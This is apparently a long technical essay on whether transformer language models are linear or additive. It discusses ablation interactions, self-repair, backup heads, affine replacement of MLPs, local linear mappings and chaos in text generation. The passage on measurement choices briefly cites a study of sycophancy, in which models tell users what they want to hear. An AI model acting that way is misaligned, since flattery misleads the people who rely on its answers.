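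Direct logit attribution assigns the whole rise in the logit of "kettle" to the induction head, because the first-layer head contributes through an attention weight. The attribution is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show that removing the first-layer head would eliminate the rise. The two heads are also a clear case of the cooperation that Wimsatt's fourth condition rules out. In this small model, though, most heads were not part of any substantial combination.

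### When the effects of removal don't add up

Ablation shows such dependence as an interaction. For two parts A and B, with effects measured as the fall in a logit,

interaction = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

Here are four pairs with made-up numbers:

| Pair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent heads | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Two heads that back each other up | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 |
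| A first-layer head and an induction head | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| A head (A) and an MLP that cancels 70% of it (B) | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the second row, each head normally contributes 1. If one is removed, the other contributes 1.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2. Adding the two individual effects gives a predicted fall of 0.4 for removing both heads, but the actual fall is 2. In the third row, the sum overestimates the fall, because removing either head alone eliminates the pair's entire contribution.

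The last row follows an example of what Rushing and Nanda (2024) call erasure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The head contributes 1 and the MLP contributes −0.7 times the head's contribution, for a total of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. Everything in this example is linear, but the two parts still interact because the MLP's output depends on the head's. Parts in sequence can therefore interact without any activation function or softmax, and a large interaction between them doesn't prove nonlinearity.

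### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues looked for such interactions in their 32-layer model. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They calculated each attention layer's direct contribution to the most probable token's logit. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

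They expected the logit to fall by at least as much as the removed layer had contributed, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the others hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the most probable token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Other researchers had suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, causes such compensation, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

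The compensation also grew roughly in proportion to the contribution the model had lost, and at layer 23 this relationship explained 92% of the variance. Someone who knew the slope could therefore have used that layer's direct contribution alone to make a good estimate of the effect of removing it. Although the effects weren't additive, they were still predictable, at least for prompts of this one type.

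Rushing and Nanda repeated the test with single heads and ordinary text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the collection of text it was trained on. They define self-repair as a head's contribution to the correct token's logit minus the amount the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of several model families.

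On this broader range of text, the regularity largely disappeared. The same head could show almost no repair on one token and more than full repair on another, where removing it improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the effect of removal. These results suggest that a part's contribution doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it, even though McGrath and colleagues had found a good fit on factual prompts.

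Part of the repair comes from the normalisation. In the worked example with "fish", removing the head leaves a stream of (3, 0), and s drops from 5 to about 2.1. The logit of "fish" becomes 6/2.1, or about 2.8, rather than the 1.2 obtained by subtracting the head's 1.8 from the original 3. Removing a single head from a real model changes s far less, but the change rescales the entire logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 15, and removing the head shrinks s by 2%, the rescaling restores about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

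Much of the remaining repair comes from erasure by small sets of neurons. When one late head was removed from Llama-7B, an early Meta model with 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the final MLP made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

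Removing a head, like any ablation, can produce internal states that no text would produce and that the model was not trained to handle. Some of the compensation may therefore be a side effect of the experiment, as the rescaling by the normalisation seems to be. The parts may combine differently in an intact model than in one with a head removed.

### Backups and interactions in later experiments

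The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 logits. Three heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the end of the text. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers this preference by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads together has an effect 1.9 times as large as the sum of their individual effects.

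The definition of interaction between two heads given above extends to larger groups. The effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing each head alone, the interactions of all pairs, the interactions of all triples, and so on. For eleven heads, the sum has 11 single effects, 55 pair interactions and 1,981 interactions among larger groups. The formula is always exact, but experiments on single heads supply only the first 11 terms.

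Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to a useless part in every measurement that considers one part at a time in the intact model. The two differ only after the part that the backup replaces is removed. Their method therefore measures each remaining head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect has grown. It ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The proof and this result are direct evidence against the third sense of "sum of its parts", prediction from isolated parts, but not against derivability.

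Interactions needn't be large everywhere. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure how a head interacts with the rest of the model by swapping its output between two prompts. They run the original prompt with the head's output from an altered prompt and measure how much of the right answer is lost. Then they run the altered prompt with the head's original output and measure how much is regained. In an additive model, the two numbers would be the same for each head, so the difference between them is the interaction.

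They ranked the heads by each experiment and compared the rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For a version of the Mary-and-John task with the names swapped, the correlation was 0.92. With prompts that differed more, it was about 0.5 in GPT-2 small. It fell to 0.15 on the names task in GPT-2 Medium and to 0.10 on a year-comparison task in GPT-2 XL. The tests also covered models from the newer Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

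Their mathematics explains the pattern. Let δ₁ be the change in the head's output between the prompts and δ₂ the change in everything that bypasses the head. The interaction is

δ₁ᵀ H̄ δ₂

where H̄ is a matrix of average second derivatives, which describes how curved the rest of the computation is. If the later layers are affine over the relevant range, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. If H̄ stays roughly constant, halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter. Adding up effects therefore works well for small changes and fails for large ones, as Wimsatt's warning about local approximations would lead one to expect.

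The same study includes transformers whose weights were compiled from short programs instead of learned in training. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was below 0.00001. These models contain the usual nonlinear steps, but the compiler stores each variable in a separate part of the stream, where other operations don't disturb it.

Some results that look like interactions may come from the choice of measurement. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about a picture when it conflicts with what they have learned to expect. It reports that removing 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B flipped many answers, and that in 85.5% of those cases removing any single head was not enough. This could happen even if the effects added perfectly. If one answer leads by 3 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2 to the lead, removing one head doesn't change the answer,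 but removing all of them takes away 4.2 logits and does. In PaliGemma 3B, the share was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

A similar problem affects *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It measures the effect of removing heads with KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. Removing the ten most important heads together had 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one kind of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. But for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads push the same logit equally far in the same direction, removing both therefore produces about twice the sum of their separate KL divergences, even if their effects on the logit add exactly. The higher ratios could reflect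 real interactions between heads, but these figures alone don't establish them.

Even the direction of an interaction needs careful interpretation. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares language models adapted for medicine, removing attention heads and certain MLP components separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, the separate effects added up to 7.6, but the joint effect was 5.8, a shortfall of 24%. The paper interprets this as redundancy. In the table of made-up pairs above, however, the induction circuit, whose heads depend on each other, produces a shortfall, while the two backups produce an excess. The components in AlphaMed-8B could therefore be successive steps in one process. The other models showed smaller interactions, which the paper doesn't interpret because nobody has replicated them.

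Researchers also disagree about whether models compensate for the loss of induction heads. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that they don't. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour from GPT-2 Large destroyed only about 4% of the benefit the model gets from repeated text. Removing a group of 184 connected heads destroyed all of it, while removing control groups of the same size destroyed 20 to 24%. The paper attributes this to backups, but many heads might instead each contribute a little, since 184 small effects can add up to a large one without any interaction.

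### Layers that cancel each other, and layers out of order

Erasure also happens between whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream, using about 100,000 tokens. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and the lowest values were around −0.4. Random vectors with 4,096 entries would almost never have similarities this far below zero. Layers further apart mostly didn't oppose each other.

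To test whether a layer's contribution causes the next layer to oppose it, they scaled that contribution up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and the relationship was close to linear. When they removed it entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing contribution, as in self-repair. The next layer completely cancelled the earlier contribution in some directions and reinforced it by about half in others.

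The final stream is still an exact sum in these models, but some of its terms partly cancel. If two neighbouring contributions are equally long and have a similarity of −0.2, a fifth of each cancels against the other. An attribution that lists every layer's contribution therefore includes amounts that the next layer removed. Many of these experiments used GPT-2, which is one of the two families without this pattern, so results about its layers may not carry over to newer models.

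Earlier researchers had tested how layers depend on each other by deleting or reordering them. Veit and colleagues did this in 2016 with image-recognition networks that add each layer's output to a running total, as transformers do. McGrath and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that these networks behave like collections of shallower networks, and that their layers often don't depend on one another. Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that transformer layers can be swapped to some extent, which Mickus and colleagues cite as a reason to describe each layer by what it adds. Lad and colleagues also found in 2024 that language models tolerate swapped layers.

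This tolerance has two possible explanations. The layers might not depend on each other much, in which case transformers would come close to meeting Wimsatt's first condition, that rearranging the parts makes no difference. Or the later layers might compensate for the disruption. Patrawala and colleagues class the tolerance of swapped layers as self-repair, which would make it a result of interaction. We can't tell from the output alone which explanation is right, just as a small effect from removing a name mover head in GPT-2 small doesn't mean that the head does little.

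Wimsatt's second condition, that removing parts changes only the amount of a property, fails on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier research had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small as responsible for the task. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those heads with outputs from prompts with other names, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 4.7 logits. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.7, so replacing the other 118 reversed about a fifth of the drop.

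## How nonlinear are trained transformers in practice?

Studies of trained transformers have found them anywhere from almost perfectly linear to hardly linear at all, partly because the studies measure different things. Some compare the residual stream before and after a layer. Some replace an MLP with an affine map and check how much worse the model gets. Others rewrite the whole calculation for one prompt as a set of matrices, or test whether a single map can retrieve many facts of the same kind.

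### From one layer to the next

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, recorded the residual stream before and after each layer in models such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT. Let each row of a matrix X be one token's vector before the layer, and let Y hold the same tokens' vectors after it. The researchers subtract the average vector from the rows of each matrix and scale each matrix so that its squared entries add up to 1. They then look for the matrix A that brings XA as close as possible to Y:

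linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and the minimum is over all matrices A. The score is 1 if a single linear map turns every "before" vector into its "after" vector, and 0 if the best map does no better than always guessing the average. Subtracting the averages removes any constant offset, so an affine layer also scores 1. The scores were close to 1 in every model tested, and the paper's headline score is 0.99.

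Much of this linearity comes from the residual connection. Suppose a layer adds to each vector an update a tenth as long that no linear map could predict. Copying the old vector is then a linear prediction with a squared error of about 1%, so the score is about 0.99 even though nothing the layer computed was linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates are indeed short compared with the vectors they are added to. When they scored only the updates, linearity fell considerably.

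Small departures from linearity can also build up. If 32 layers of the kind just described followed one another, their additions would account for about 27% of the final vector's squared length, and a linear map from the first layer's input to the last layer's output would score only 0.73. An average can also hide rare exceptions, as in some layers of OPT-1.3B, where the linear map fitted most tokens well but had very large errors on a few.

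In models with published intermediate versions, the linearity score gradually fell during pretraining, the main phase of training on general text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, raised the score for the layers' own contributions in all 28 combinations of model and task that Razzhigaev and colleagues tried, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) applied the same score to two models that accept images and text, both built on Mistral-7B. They report almost perfect linearity, even for what the layers add. But their sample contained only 1,563 text tokens, and each vector had 4,096 entries. A linear map with 4,096 inputs can generally fit 1,563 tokens exactly, whatever the layer does, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The text score is therefore no evidence that these layers are linear. The image score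 is more informative, because the sample had 21,964 image tokens, but only if the fit used all of them together.

### Replacing an MLP with an affine map

Measuring an MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream avoids the problem with the residual connection. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) computed the best affine map from input to output for each of the 12 MLPs in each of three small models, then measured how much of the output's variance the map explained on held-out text.

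In the smallest GPT-2 model, the share of variance explained by an affine map ranged from 99.6% at layer 2 to 22% at layer 8, counting from layer 0. Pythia-160M has the same width, number of layers and activation function, but its pattern was different, with a share of 45% at layer 1 compared with GPT-2's 95%. How linear an MLP is therefore depends on what it learned in training, and we can't infer it from the activation function. Each model's pattern stayed nearly the same when Whipp switched the test text from Wikipedia to *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

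Such tests can exaggerate nonlinearity if the fit is poor. In one layer, the best affine map, which can be solved for directly, explains 95% of the variance, but a map that Whipp trained step by step explained only about 25% after 3,000 steps. Whipp also added a small set of products between pairs of inputs to try to capture what the affine map missed, but in most layers these explained less than one additional percentage point of the variance.

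Even a correct fit doesn't show how much the model depends on the nonlinearity. To test this, researchers replace the MLP with the affine map and measure the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

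The share of variance an affine map explains can be a poor guide to how much perplexity rises when the map replaces the MLP. At layer 0 of llama-160m, the map explained 96% of the variance, but using it in place of the MLP raised perplexity by 76 points, from about 41. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, affine maps explained only 4 to 7%, yet replacing either MLP with its map raised perplexity by just 3 to 5 points, from 19.8. Whipp treats the TinyLlama figures as only a rough indication.

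One reason for the disagreement is that explained variance depends mostly on the largest numbers in the output, while later layers may rely on small ones. In layer 2 of GPT-2, an extreme case, nearly all the variance that the map explains lies in a single direction, and the map explains only 16% of the variance in the median entry of the output vector.

In six models, Balogh replaced one MLP at a time with an affine map fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the change in perplexity.

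| Model | Layers tested | Lowest rise in perplexity | Highest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 28.6% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 31.7% (layer 2) |
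| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

Replacing any single MLP in GPT-2 Large with an affine map does little damage. Replacing the first MLP in Pythia-2.8B ruins the model, raising perplexity from about 18 to over 100. The table omits layer 0 of GPT-2 Medium, whose replacement Balogh also describes as catastrophic. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4%, but in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, replacing any tested layer raised it by at least 4%.

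Balogh suspects that the two families differ because of how their layers are arranged. In GPT-2, the MLP's input already includes the output of the same layer's attention heads, whereas in Pythia the heads and the MLP run in parallel, which may leave more of the computation to the MLP. This is plausible, but the families also differ in position encoding and training data, and no experiment separated these factors.

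### Which tokens need the nonlinearity?

An affine replacement also harms predictions much more on some tokens than on others. Balogh measured the harm as the rise in −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise was 0.003, which lowers that probability by 0.3%. For one token in 20, the rise was 0.45 or more, which lowers it by over a third.

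Balogh found that a token's identity barely predicts whether it needs the nonlinear step. On one set of Wikipedia articles, replacing the MLP with an affine map caused a large average increase in error for 221 tokens. Of the 149 that also appeared in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still had a large increase, while for 40 the affine map did better than the MLP. The correlation between a token's error increases in the two sets was 0.04, and on a set of fiction it was −0.06. Thirteen features, including a word's frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of the variation.

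Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on the context and not on the token. The evidence that it doesn't depend on the token is strong, but context didn't help much with prediction either. Balogh trained simple classifiers to distinguish positions where the nonlinearity matters little from positions where it matters a lot. Given one random position of each kind, a last-layer classifier that used only what context had added to the token's vector ranked the two correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for one that used only the token's embedding. Guessing would give 50%. At layer 1 the two classifiers were practically equal. Prediction may be hard partly because how much the nonlinearity matters depends on which word actually comes next, which the classifiers weren't given.

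### Replacing several MLPs at once

Replacements that do little damage individually can do much more together. Balogh replaced the MLPs in 12 middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, layers 4 to 15, at once. Each replacement alone had raised perplexity by at most 2.5%. If those increases had compounded, perplexity would have risen by about 34%, but it rose by 246%, so most of the damage came from interaction between the replacements. Each map had been fitted to the inputs its layer receives in the intact model, and replacing the earlier MLPs changes those inputs.

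Balogh then replaced the same 12 layers one at a time, briefly retraining the rest of the model after each step. The first five replacements together did not raise perplexity, but after all 12 replacements, perplexity was still 72% above its original level.

Replacing the MLPs in four layers with affine maps and retraining for much longer on Wikipedia text brought perplexity on other Wikipedia articles to 10.2% below the original model's. Balogh takes this as evidence that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers had been "actively harmful", but a control experiment weakens that conclusion. With further training the improvement reached 13.5%, while an ordinary GPT-2 Medium with all its MLPs intact improved by 14.8% after comparable training. Only a version that could mix each affine map with the original MLP did better, at 17.3%. The retrained model with four affine layers also became 38.6% worse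 on fiction.

These experiments are useful mainly because they directly test the effect on predictions. However, Balogh's and Whipp's papers are single-author preprints about small, older models, and Balogh replaced several layers only in GPT-2 Medium. The experiments also leave attention and normalisation in place, so even a model with 12 affine MLPs is far from linear.

### An exact matrix for one prompt

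A different kind of result seems to show that much larger models are linear after all. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote the calculation for a given prompt as a set of matrices, one for each token. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the tokens' embeddings, and y is the final vector from which the model computes the logits, then

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

In Llama 3.2 3B, each J is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix. The reconstruction error was about a millionth of the normal variation in y's entries, or about a thousandth with lower-precision numbers. Golden applied the method to models from six families, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

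The method extends the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which fixing the attention weights makes a simplified transformer linear. Golden also fixes the scale factors in the normalisation and part of each MLP. Many current models use gated MLPs, which compute two linear versions of the input, apply the activation function to one, and multiply the two entry by entry. Golden fixes the activated version at its value for the given prompt, so only the other version varies with the input. Much the same approach works for GELU, because it multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. This avoids the obstacle that Mickus and colleagues saw in the activation function, but only for one prompt at a time.

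The function x² shows why this isn't a way to predict outputs. At x = 3, we can write x² as x · x and hold one factor at 3. This gives the linear rule "multiply by 3", which correctly gives 9. At x = 4, the same rule gives 12, but the correct answer is 16. We need a new rule, "multiply by 4", and to find it we have to work out the fixed factor from the new input.

| x | x² | "Multiply by 3" | Tangent at 3, 6x − 9 |
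|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 15 |

The table also includes the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at x = 3 and has the same slope there. The tangent stays close to x² for a short distance, while "multiply by 3" has only half the right slope and departs from the curve immediately. Golden's matrices have the same weakness as "multiply by 3". Golden acknowledges that they reproduce the output only at the exact prompt they were computed for, so every new prompt requires new ones, and that they would be extremely different a short distance away. In this respect a transformer differs from the two-neuron network for exclusive-or, which is linear within each of its three pieces.

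A matrix that exactly reproduces a model's output for one input is also no evidence that the model is linear, because such a matrix exists for any function. For any nonzero input vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) maps x to y. Golden's matrices are more useful than this one because they come from the model's own intermediate values. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main output directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "highway", and possible next words such as "most" and "only".

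One of Golden's experiments shows how closely a matrix depends on its prompt. Golden took the matrix for an intermediate layer from the prompt "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the calculation for "Here is a painting of the". Without this change, Qwen 3 8B described two people next to a building, but with it, the model wrote about a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix pushed the answer towards its original prompt instead of reproducing the model's usual answer to the new one.

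### One map for many facts

A linear map is useful for prediction if it also works on inputs not used to construct it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this with facts in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They used 47 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and worked mainly with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

For each relation they proceeded as follows:

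1. They gave the model eight examples, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet".
2. For each example, they took the stream vector s at the end of the name in an earlier layer, and the final vector o from which the model predicts "trumpet".
3. They calculated how small changes in s would change o, which gives a matrix, and averaged these matrices and the corresponding constants over the eight examples.
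4. They applied the resulting affine map, o ≈ βWs + b, to new names, and counted how often it led to the same first token as the full model. The number β corrects for the fact that W alone underestimates the change in o.

For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model on most of the new names. For the heads of companies, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode so many possible names linearly in a single layer. So relations that look alike to a reader can differ greatly in how linearly the model handles them.

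They also checked whether the map reflects how the model gets its answers. They ran it in reverse to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". In the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as inserting the vector of someone who plays the guitar.

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) applied the method to relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, and to other relations between words. It also tested a purely linear map, without the constant b. In GPT-J, this map agreed with the model in 90% of cases for 14 relations between word forms, but in 40% for the other relations. With the constant included, the rates were 95% and 61%.

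The results varied between languages. In Llama-7B, the purely linear map agreed on 56% of plurals across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, and the affine map on 68%. For the typical colours of things, the rates were 19% and 70%, so most of the affine map's agreement on colours depended on its constant.

These success rates are evidence of predictive power, because the researchers tested the maps on names and words they hadn't used to build them. But the maps replace only the later part of the calculation. They did much worse when applied to a name's original embedding, before the early layers had added the model's stored information about it. Both studies also tested only cases that the model answered correctly, and chose the starting layer that worked best for each relation. Each relation needs its own map, and someone has to know which map to use for a given prompt.

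### What "highly nonlinear" can mean

Every transformer is nonlinear as a function from text to logits, and no experiment here suggests otherwise. Whether one is "highly nonlinear" depends on the measure. By explained variance, layer 0 of llama-160m is almost linear, while the tested layers of TinyLlama-1.1B are hardly linear at all. But measured by how much damage an affine replacement does, layer 0 of llama-160m is more nonlinear than the TinyLlama layers.

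The phrase can reasonably mean that no single affine map could replace a whole model, or a dozen MLPs at once. But not every part is far from linear on every input, since replacing any one MLP in GPT-2 Large with an affine map makes the model less than 4% worse. The neurons in that model do interact nonlinearly, as Havlík's premise says, but we can't tell from that how much the nonlinearity matters.

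A low linearity score doesn't make a system unpredictable either. The exclusive-or network's output is completely predictable, even though the best linear fit explains none of its variance.

Nobody appears to have published such measurements for frontier models, the most capable current systems. The experiments require a model's weights or internal vectors, which the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude don't release. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, but that test used Golden's method, which would give an exact result however nonlinear the model was. The largest model in the replacement experiments has 2.8 billion parameters.

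The trends in small models don't allow a confident extrapolation. Within the Pythia family, Balogh found that the median degradation from replacing an MLP fell as models grew, but the degradation at layer 0 rose from 27% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 513% in the 2.8-billion one. Whipp's results suggest less linearity in a larger model, since affine maps explained far less of the variance in TinyLlama-1.1B than in llama-160m.

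## Does nonlinearity make the outputs unpredictable?

Predictions often fail because a system is sensitive to small errors, which is different from being nonlinear. In weather forecasting, for example, a small error in what forecasters know about today's weather grows until it makes the forecast useless. Many nonlinear systems aren't sensitive in this way, and some linear ones magnify errors just as fast. Experiments from 2026 found both stable and chaotic behaviour in a single language model with its weights unchanged. Engineers can make a model's answers exactly repeatable without making it any less nonlinear.

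### Three maps

A map here is a function that we apply repeatedly, using each result as the next input. Suppose we know the starting value only to within 10⁻¹⁰.

The map x → x², on numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, is nonlinear. Starting from 0.9, repeated squaring gives 0.81, 0.656 and 0.430, and the values keep falling towards 0. A small error in the starting value grows to almost four times its original size after three steps, but after six steps it is less than a tenth of its original size.

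The map x → 2x is linear, and the formula 2ⁿx gives its value after n steps directly. The map doubles any error at every step, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to 0.86 after 33 steps. But the value doubles too. A starting value of 0.3 grows to about 2.6 billion over the same 33 steps, so the percentage error stays the same.

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), keeps every value between 0 and 1. From 0.3 it goes to 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. A single step can multiply a small error by as much as 4 or shrink it almost to nothing, and on average it doubles the error. If one sequence starts from 0.3 and another from 0.3000000001, the difference between them grows as large as the values themselves after about 33 steps. Mathematicians call this behavior chaos, meaning that the values stay within bounds and never settle into a cycle, while small errors grow exponentially.

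| Map | Linear? | Value after n steps | Error of 10⁻¹⁰ after 33 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² (from 0.9) | No | x to the power 2ⁿ | Practically 0 |
| 2x | Yes | 2ⁿx | 0.86, on a value in the billions |
| 4x(1 − x) | No | sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ is the starting value | About as large as the values |

Even the chaotic map has a formula, but it doesn't help much when the starting value is uncertain, because the factor 2ⁿ multiplies any error in θ. Each further step of the forecast requires about one more binary digit of the starting value. With an exact start and exact arithmetic, we could calculate every step, but the number of decimal places doubles each time (0.3, 0.84, 0.5376, 0.99434496), and after 33 steps there would be more than eight billion. Computers therefore round, and two computers that keep 16 digits but round differently will get unrelated results after about 53 steps.

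Nonlinearity is necessary for chaos but not sufficient. A linear map that keeps magnifying errors also magnifies almost every starting value, so the values don't stay within bounds.

We also know a language model's starting point better than the weather's. Forecasters can only estimate the state of the atmosphere, but a prompt is a list of token numbers and the weights are stored digits, so an engineer can know both exactly. Two runs with the same prompt and weights can differ only because of rounding or random draws.

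### Lyapunov exponents, layers and tokens

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small errors grow. If δ₀ is a tiny initial error and δₙ the error after n steps, then

|δₙ| ≈ |δ₀| e^(λn)

For a map of a single number, the exponent λ is the long-run average of ln |f′(x)| over the values the map visits, where f′ is the slope. The doubling map has an exponent of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the logistic map has the same exponent for almost every starting value. The squaring map's exponent is negative because its slope approaches 0. A positive exponent indicates chaos only if the values stay within bounds.

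This idea fits a single forward pass poorly. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, point out that every layer has its own weights, so a forward pass doesn't apply one map repeatedly. The pass also ends after a fixed number of layers, 28 in their main model, so there is no long run to average over. We can measure how much a pass magnifies a small error, but only as one finite factor.

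In an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the effect of small changes to a token's embedding grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, the effect was almost exactly proportional to the original change, as it would be in a linear system.

Errors grow mainly through the weight matrices, which are linear, and through the products of queries, keys and values in attention, rather than through nonlinear functions such as softmax and ReLU. Softmax at least halves any small error in its inputs, and ReLU never enlarges one. Jaca and colleagues found that normalisation, which is also nonlinear, counteracts growth because it removes the part of an error that points along the vector being normalised and scales down the rest when that vector is long.

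The exponent suits text generation better, since the program applies the same model for every new token and adds the output to the input. But each output is a discrete token. Suppose "fish" leads "help" by 1.2 logits and an error changes that lead by 0.001. Greedy decoding picks "fish" either way, and the next round starts from exactly the same embedding. The error survives only in the keys and values stored for earlier positions. The same error can switch the words only if they are nearly tied. Choosing a token therefore either keeps the error out of the next input embedding or produces a different text, and smooth exponential growth describes neither case.

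### Does generated text diverge chaotically?

Jaca and colleagues changed the embeddings of a prompt very slightly, generated text greedily from both versions, and compared the internal states. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their states sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and their states quickly moved apart.

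The researchers interpret this as evidence of chaos, but it is weak evidence for a Lyapunov exponent. They acknowledge that the jumps prevent a robust estimate, and exponential curves fitted the distances poorly. They propose counting the tokens until the first difference instead. The changes they made were close to the smallest steps that the model's 16-bit numbers can represent, so rounding may have influenced the results. All the generated texts came from one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

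Their other tests are less direct. A recurrence plot marks every pair of moments at which the internal states are similar. In the later layers, these plots had many short diagonal lines, as they do for the Lorenz system, a classic chaotic model of convection. Each line means two stretches of text resemble each other for a while and then differ. Any text that returns to an earlier topic in new words could produce such lines, even if the model is insensitive to small changes. They also estimated that the states occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available, but this is also true of many systems that aren't chaotic.

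One experiment compared the texts generated from a prompt and from a slightly altered version of it, while limiting how many recent tokens each token could attend to. With a moderate limit, the prompts passed out of range while the two texts were still identical, and the texts never diverged. With a larger limit, they diverged after a delay. Attention can therefore carry a tiny difference forward until two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, when it can change which one is chosen.

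### Random draws

People who ask a chatbot the same question twice usually get two different answers, mostly because the program picks tokens at random. Before the softmax, it divides the logits z by the temperature T:

p = softmax(z / T)

The 77% probability of "fish" in the earlier example, with a lead of 1.2 logits over "help", is for a temperature of 1. It would be 65% at a temperature of 2, 92% at 0.5, and over 99.99% at 0.1. At each temperature, the weights and the prompt determine the probabilities, and only the draw is random. At a temperature of 1, someone who doesn't know the random numbers can guess the next word correctly 77% of the time at best. But they can predict that 1,000 draws will produce "fish" about 770 times, with a standard deviation of about 13.

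The uncertainty builds up over a long answer. If the most probable token has a 90% probability at each of 200 steps, the chance that the program picks it every time is less than one in a billion, so the exact wording almost never recurs.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should make the answers repeat. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Mira Murati's AI company Thinking Machines, points this out.

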